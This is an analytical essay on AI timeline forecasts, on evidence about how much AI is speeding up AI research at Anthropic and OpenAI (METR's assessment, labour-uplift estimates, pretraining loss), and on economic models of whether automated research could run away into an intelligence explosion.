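AI Impacts has surveyed many machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall. But even after the surprising progress of 2022, experts still predicted that some milestones would come later than they did.

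AI researchers' long-range dates are hard to trust because they depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. When it asked the same about every occupation, the median was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "task" made the researchers think of a test, while "occupation" made them think of a person with clients and colleagues. The answers also depended heavily on whether AI Impacts gave a year and asked for a probability or gave a probability and asked for a year.

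The newest large expert forecast comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts. LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs.

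| Who | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2030 |
| Metaculus and Manifold forecasting platforms, combined | December 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
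| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work | 2050 |

The LEAP panel gave a later date than the 2023 researchers for what looks like an easier achievement, despite three more years of rapid progress. The definitions can't explain the later date, so who was asked must matter a great deal. The panel includes superforecasters, the group that Todd found slowest to expect recent progress. It also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and would probably give an earlier date now. Its 2050 forecast is still useful, because the panel could have underestimated progress on benchmarks and still be right that replacing experts takes much longer than outscoring them.

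Lee's main complaint is about a different forecast, "AGI 2027", which is the last of nine predictions for the coming year in the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*. Benaich grades his own predictions fairly strictly, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But he didn't define AGI, so he will have to decide what he meant by it before he can grade this prediction next October.

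### Twenty-five researchers in 2025

Interviews can show the reasons behind forecasts, which a median does not show. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

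Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about what comes next and when. Most of those inside the leading companies saw a fairly clear route to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and one doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field. Fifteen thought that having good ideas, or recognising them, was a separate skill from carrying them out. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

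Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share can't be generalized to the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to accept. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, though they deliberately included people who disagreed. The interviews are therefore better evidence about why researchers disagree than about how many hold each view.

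### Hope, selection and money

Many people suspect that forecasters expect technology to save them from death just in time. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly forecast that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the predicted dates all fell around each forecaster's seventieth birthday. Writers later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

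A larger sample did not confirm the law. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of AI and found many dates well before the forecaster's likely death and many well after it. The law also fits current forecasts badly. A date of 2027 is within nearly everyone's lifetime, and many of those who expect AI soonest are afraid of it. Three-quarters of the people in the AI Digest survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

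Selection bias is a more serious problem. AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they already followed the subject closely. AI companies also attract people who believe in rapid progress, while universities may have the opposite bias. One academic told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion there risked seeming "a bit of a crackpot", and another described scepticism as part of academic culture.

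AI companies also have a financial reason to predict early dates because they need investors, as several of the more sceptical researchers noted in the interviews. But these companies see their newest models months before anyone else, and on Todd's figures their leaders have recently been more accurate than disinterested forecasters. An outsider can reasonably add some time to their dates to correct for the bias, rather than dismissing them.

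Anthropic has said it expects AGI, or something close to it, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by the middle of that year, and that AI will by then be making research engineering inside AI companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's staff already report a much larger speedup than that, so if they are even roughly right, Redwood's forecast of the speedup was too low. Outsiders may not find out who was right until later, because they can't test unreleased models, and half of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

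## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The forecasts for 2027 depend on two numbers that are easy to confuse. Acceleration is the present rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. METR put Anthropic's acceleration at about two, while its staff put their labour uplift at about twelve. The acceleration is probably real, though nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how large it is. The uplift is probably well below twelve, and a smaller uplift could still explain the acceleration if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power.

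### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

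The main public estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but that range depends on METR's method being right. Other analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and its staff would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

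The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, but it doesn't choose between these explanations. It also warns that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, and that the scores cover well-specified tasks, so they may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

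Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. As Mowshowitz explains, anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, but the internal models rule that out. A jump may still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph finds that the points fit quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped with Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, and a company can make that kind of change only occasionally. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is closer to 1.6 than to 1.9.

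A more serious challenge is that AI agents may not have caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion page that dates from 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of frontier progress had already doubled once, in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Only OpenAI's models began improving faster then. Anthropic's sped up about a year later, also roughly twofold. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why the same training method, adopted later, couldn't explain Anthropic's.

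METR agrees that factors other than AI probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. But it thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration now, perhaps 80 per cent, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, along with estimates of algorithmic progress, to keep them from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the point that nostalgebraist disputes.

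There is some reason to trust it. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People whose findings contradict their expectations are less likely to have read their hopes or fears into the data. METR also reported findings that point the other way, including that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

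Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when its models improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it is plausible the models of mid-July had already crossed it. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whether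 the rule takes effect will depend on how the company rounds.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra's step from a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift depends on several assumptions. Since capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up:

growth in capability = growth in compute + growth in efficiency

Suppose compute and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as compute, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range extends down to 2 to allow for causes other than AI.

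The next step is to ask how much labour this takes. In the simplest version, labour L and experiment compute X matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.5 × X^0.5

If X stays on its old path, L has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, which gives Cotra's four to nine times. L then has to rise further, to about 10, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring used to make up for this, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more every month just to keep the faster pace steady.

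Cotra's tenfold uplift means that a single researcher thinks, reads and talks ten times as fast. This would help much more than giving every researcher ten colleagues, because ten people duplicate one another's work and have to hold meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same definition, and Greenblatt thought even a fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time.

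The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. This table shows the labour uplift needed to double the overall pace, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Algorithms must improve 2× as fast | 2.5× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and experiment compute count equally, and compute stays on trend | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour counts slightly more (0.55 against 0.45), and compute stays on trend | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
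| They count equally, and experiment compute is at twice its trend | 2 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Experiment compute rises above trend in step with labour uplift | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The result depends heavily on what happened to experiment compute and only modestly on the exact weights. Anthropic has not published enough about experiment compute to tell which row is right.

### Who gets the credit for extra compute

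Tadepalli's main criticism is that Cotra's calculation assumes the top row. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli supposes that AI makes researchers K times as productive and that the company responds by giving them K times as much experiment compute. With weights of 0.55 for researcher productivity and 0.45 for compute, AI then accounts for 55 per cent of the joint effect. METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If that figure actually measures the joint effect, AI itself accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration and the extra compute for 36 per cent.

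One of the researchers METR interviewed said that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This would be expected if AI had made experiments easy to write, leaving people to compete for the chips to run them. It suggests that the researcher's company had a strong reason to buy more chips but had not bought enough to end the shortage.

Tadepalli accepts that the calculation assumes extra compute costs the same however much a company uses, which is probably false. Chips are scarce, and those Anthropic gives to researchers can't train the next model or serve customers. But for AI's share to reach METR's 80 per cent, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling of compute. Tadepalli also doubts that labour matters so much more than compute that the problem disappears, because AI companies spend more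 on research computing than on research staff.

The bottom row of the table is still hard to believe. METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If experiment compute normally grows at that rate, raising it to 2.5 or 3 times its trend within a year would require roughly eight or nine times as much as the year before. A company might manage half of that by reallocating chips. The third row, with experiment compute at twice its trend, therefore seems a better guess than either extreme.

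METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers so productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. METR's way of counting is defensible for explaining the past year, but Tadepalli's is more useful for predicting the next one, because a company can copy a better model to every researcher at once but can't raise its computing power to twice the usual level every year.

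### What staff reports can show

Cotra found it striking that a required uplift of about 10 was close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weaker if the required figure is really 3 or 4, and there are good reasons to think staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

The best evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, in which experienced programmers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. AI made them about 20 per cent slower, though they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, so the result isn't evidence of whether AI helps now, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

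*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, more and more programmers refused to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused probably gain the most from AI, so the trial would understate its benefit. Other programmers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that the new data were unreliable.

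METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ when, for example, AI takes an hour to build an interactive chart that would have taken a researcher a week, but the researcher might never have thought the chart worth a week's work. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

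Anthropic's polls asked about speed. If its staff overstate to the same degree as METR's sample, the 12-fold figure shrinks to a roughly 6- to 8-fold gain in value, which is still very large. The wording is also a problem. Tadepalli suspects that people who readily say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they are 1,100 per cent more productive. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

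Kwa estimates the uplift from code output rather than opinions. Code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic itself calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the standard formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely depends on how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If other work can't be replaced, a given coding speedup helps research less. But researchers must then have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding by much more than eightfold to produce so much of it.

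Kwa's estimate is lower if AI's code is longer than necessary. In METR's early trial, programmers who used AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task. Correcting for that, and for the fact that AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most, lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree. This estimate applies to the spring, before the latest internal models, and would be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis.

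### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) contains the staff survey behind Tadepalli's estimate of a 1.3-fold uplift. The typical researcher surveyed would give up either 30 per cent of the team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount rather than go back to GPT 5.2.

Both answers can be converted into an estimate of how much AI speeds up each person. In the model that Tadepalli uses, doubling everyone's speed has the same effect as quadrupling the number of people, because people get in one another's way. Losing 40 per cent of a team therefore cuts its effective speed to the square root of 0.6, or 77 per cent, of what it was, and AI has to make each remaining person 1.3 times as fast to compensate. Losing 30 per cent of compute also gives 1.3, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. It is reassuring that two differently worded questions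 give the same estimate.

Under the same rules, a sevenfold uplift would make the models worth more to Anthropic than 98 per cent of its researchers, because matching that uplift without AI would take 49 times as many people. The company should also rather lose 91 per cent of its experiment compute than its models. Few managers would agree. The headcount comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents depend on people to direct them, and the remaining 2 per cent of the staff couldn't supervise the work of everyone who had left. The compute comparison doesn't have this weakness, because it leaves the staff in place.

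A 1.3-fold uplift would raise the overall pace by only 10 to 12 per cent, according to Tadepalli. Since the question used GPT 5.2 as the baseline, the full effect of AI must be larger. In METR's spring survey, when models somewhat better than GPT 5.2 were available, workers put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times. Multiplying that range by 1.3 gives 1.8 to 2.6. This estimate is crude, because the two surveys asked different people and the periods overlap, but it is close to Kwa's and far below 12.

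OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, and that the typical researcher was running four agents (Tunguz, 2026, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*). Because a day has three eight-hour shifts, this is about the same as each researcher keeping one agent running around the clock. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly objects to reading the figure as a threefold gain in research, since an agent can run all night without finding anything.

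Anthropic's equivalent figure is higher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Output might not rise to match, because the paper also found that even outside technical jobs, employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Human attention has become the limit, and staff now spend time building tools to track what the agents are doing.

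The agents still need human attention for longer work. OpenAI says that people helped with more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In September the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still choose the priorities and judge the results, and that overall progress probably lags behind the growth in code and experiments.

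Spending on coding agents is harder to dismiss as evidence that AI is speeding up research. Udinmwen reports that top researchers at OpenAI use as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, or several million dollars' worth over a working year. OpenAI presumably pays less than the list price for its own models, and some of the work may be waste. Still, it could use the same chips to serve paying customers, so its managers must think the heaviest users are getting a great deal done.

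Google DeepMind's recovery, which Tadepalli also cites, was quick. Six months earlier, its best-known public model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, far behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview. DeepMind's figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. But the recovery is only weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Google has enormous computing resources and could have caught up by using more of them, and Anthropic may still have a lead in models that nobody outside the company has seen.

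### The fall in pretraining loss

All these estimates depend on benchmarks or opinions. Pretraining loss is a different measure. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations it is choosing between. A model with a perplexity of four predicts the text better than one with a perplexity of eight. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss is also better.

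In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, that means perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

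Sevenfold is much more than METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic, but AI isn't necessarily the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If this explanation is right, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied the ideas its staff had saved up in the meantime, and then used computing power it couldn't use well before.

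This explanation fits the timing closely. It also means that the old rate of progress was unusually low, which raises the ratio of the new rate to the old. At that ratio, nine months at the new pace equals more than five years at the old one, so two years of saved-up ideas seem too few to explain the speedup. But this shortfall matters less if the old rate was low because the company's pretraining was stuck. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, only that any alternative has to improve on it.

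OpenAI's loss breaks its trend, but two indexes of the company's capabilities do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on this difference. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model can predict text much better without solving proportionately more problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a related reason for caution. Loss measures the raw model before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve scientific problems and write working code, so it doesn't reflect gains or failures at that later stage.

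The loss data show that pretraining at OpenAI suddenly got much better in 2026, but not how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. They also can't confirm METR's estimate, which is for a different company.

### What would settle the dispute

The evidence fits a labour uplift of perhaps 3 to 5 at Anthropic by the autumn, combined with considerably more experiment compute than usual. That would be enough to double the pace in the third row of the table, and it is what one might expect if Kwa's 2.5 was right for the spring and the models have improved since. But an uplift of 2 or 8 would not be shocking.

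The most useful missing number is experiment compute per researcher for each quarter since early 2024, which would show which row of the table applies. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute as one of three measures of the pace of development, and it has released a first snapshot. A single snapshot can't show a change in trend, and a breakdown that combined experiments with the training of final models wouldn't show how much compute went to experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

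A company could also measure the uplift directly. It could give each new internal model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, and compare what the two halves discovered over a month. Programmers may refuse to work without AI, but they would probably accept the previous model for that long. The company should measure how much computing power each team's ideas save in reaching a given level of capability, since lines of code and hours of agent time can rise without any discovery. Repeating the trial for several models would show whether each one adds more than the last. The company would lose some research time, and the two halves could not share discoveries during the month, which is probably why no company has announced such a trial.

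Without a trial, Anthropic could at least ask its own staff OpenAI's question, with no AI at all as the alternative. METR suggests asking managers as well, since they see what a whole team produces. If people who report a twelvefold uplift would give up only 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep AI, that figure can't be the kind of uplift Cotra's calculation assumes.

The next few models will also provide a way to test these explanations without anyone's cooperation. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic has merely adopted a better training method, its models' scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new, steeper slope. If extra compute caused much of the speedup, scores should rise more slowly once the company can no longer raise its experiment budget faster than usual. If AI is the main cause, better models should make the line steeper again during 2027.

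## Whether faster AI research would keep getting faster

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could now stay at its new level, or each better model could raise it again until people could no longer keep up. Only the second outcome would be a singularity. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that a few good generations of models are not enough to tell which outcome to expect.

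Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research would keep getting faster only if their number grew faster than new discoveries got harder to make.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same because the work gets harder as fast as the workforce grows.

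### The condition for a runaway

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let L be research effort. Economists often assume that:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of L gives:

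growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if r = λ/β is above 1. Here r, the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long.

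| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.87 months | 1.23 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 months | 6.5 months |
| Ten doublings in all (a thousandfold gain) | 5.8 months | 30 months |
| Twenty doublings in all (a millionfold gain) | 7.2 months | 23 years |
| Infinitely many doublings | 7.7 months | Never |

A modest difference in r determines whether a millionfold gain takes seven months or 23 years. But progress that eventually slows can still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software would improve 64-fold in the first eleven months.

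The value of r shows whether progress speeds up, but how sharply it does so depends on the gap between λ and β. Forethought also works through a case with r at 0.7, but sets λ to 1, which makes β about 1.43. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and the gain in the first year is about thirtyfold.

### Estimates of r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared growth with research effort in fields including computer chips, farming and medicine. They found that maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more research effort.

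Thorstad uses Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips to argue against a runaway. But in those figures, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. That r is too high to use for AI software, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bloom measures effort by spending, which buys equipment as well as researchers. A runaway in software alone would have more researchers but no more equipment.

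Epoch AI made similar estimates for software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field. According to Forethought, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, updated this work for Epoch AI by counting published papers. Their central estimates for three areas of AI ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extended well below 1.

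Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the three estimates to project how quickly progress would speed up. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, if the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

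However, a λ of 1.40 is oddly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect some of them to duplicate one another's work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore describes λ as at most 1. Most likely, some of the gains attributed to researchers came from something else. Chan and colleagues suggest one possible source, the rapid growth in computing power throughout the period. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. If much of the progress came from computing power, r itself is lower, and progress might not speed up at all.

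Ho and Whitfill's second method estimates research effort from OpenAI's computing and staff instead of counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r about 0.96.

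*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly takes both research effort and software efficiency to have tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But it also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers some older estimates of software progress too conservative. So r could be above or below 1, depending mainly on how fast software efficiency grows, which outsiders can't measure well. OpenAI also says that the share of its research compute used for coding agents rose 100-fold in the six months to July, so the past may be a poor guide to 2026.

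### Before AI does all the research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that, while people still do part of the work, acceleration could sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain so far has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent a point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. The staff have since reported a twelvefold gain, but they were using newer models that presumably score higher,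 and staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon.

Crossing that threshold might speed up progress only temporarily, because training has its own bottlenecks. If two necessary parts of training each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

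Most of the models treat better software as a way to run more AI researchers, but runaway progress would also need those researchers to get better. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord calls growth in the number of copies a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, because a company could also choose to make its AI more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of progress separately. In that model, efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, while capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most important limit.

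### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Full automation would give a company a far larger research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, each day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But the AIs would have to share the computing power that a few thousand people now use for experiments.

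If those researchers think harder about which experiments to run, they may need fewer of them. σ, the elasticity of substitution that Jones and Tonetti applied to the whole economy, measures how easily that extra thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer to its title question depends heavily on σ.

| How well labour replaces experiments | What a software runaway requires |
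|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Partly (σ equal to 1) | r above 2 if labour and compute count equally, or above 3 if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | Each discovery has to make the next one easier |

The middle row already counts against a runaway. Ho and Whitfill prefer the two-thirds weight, which divides all their central estimates by three and leaves them below 1. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because it would let even a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion.

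To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies greatly increased the computing power they used per employee. Treating all computing power as alike, Whitfill and Wu got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

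But the largest models were growing too, and a test run at close to full size needed so much more computing power each year that it became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. The companies kept paying for such tests, which suggests that they had no good substitute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

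The data can't show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, across the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

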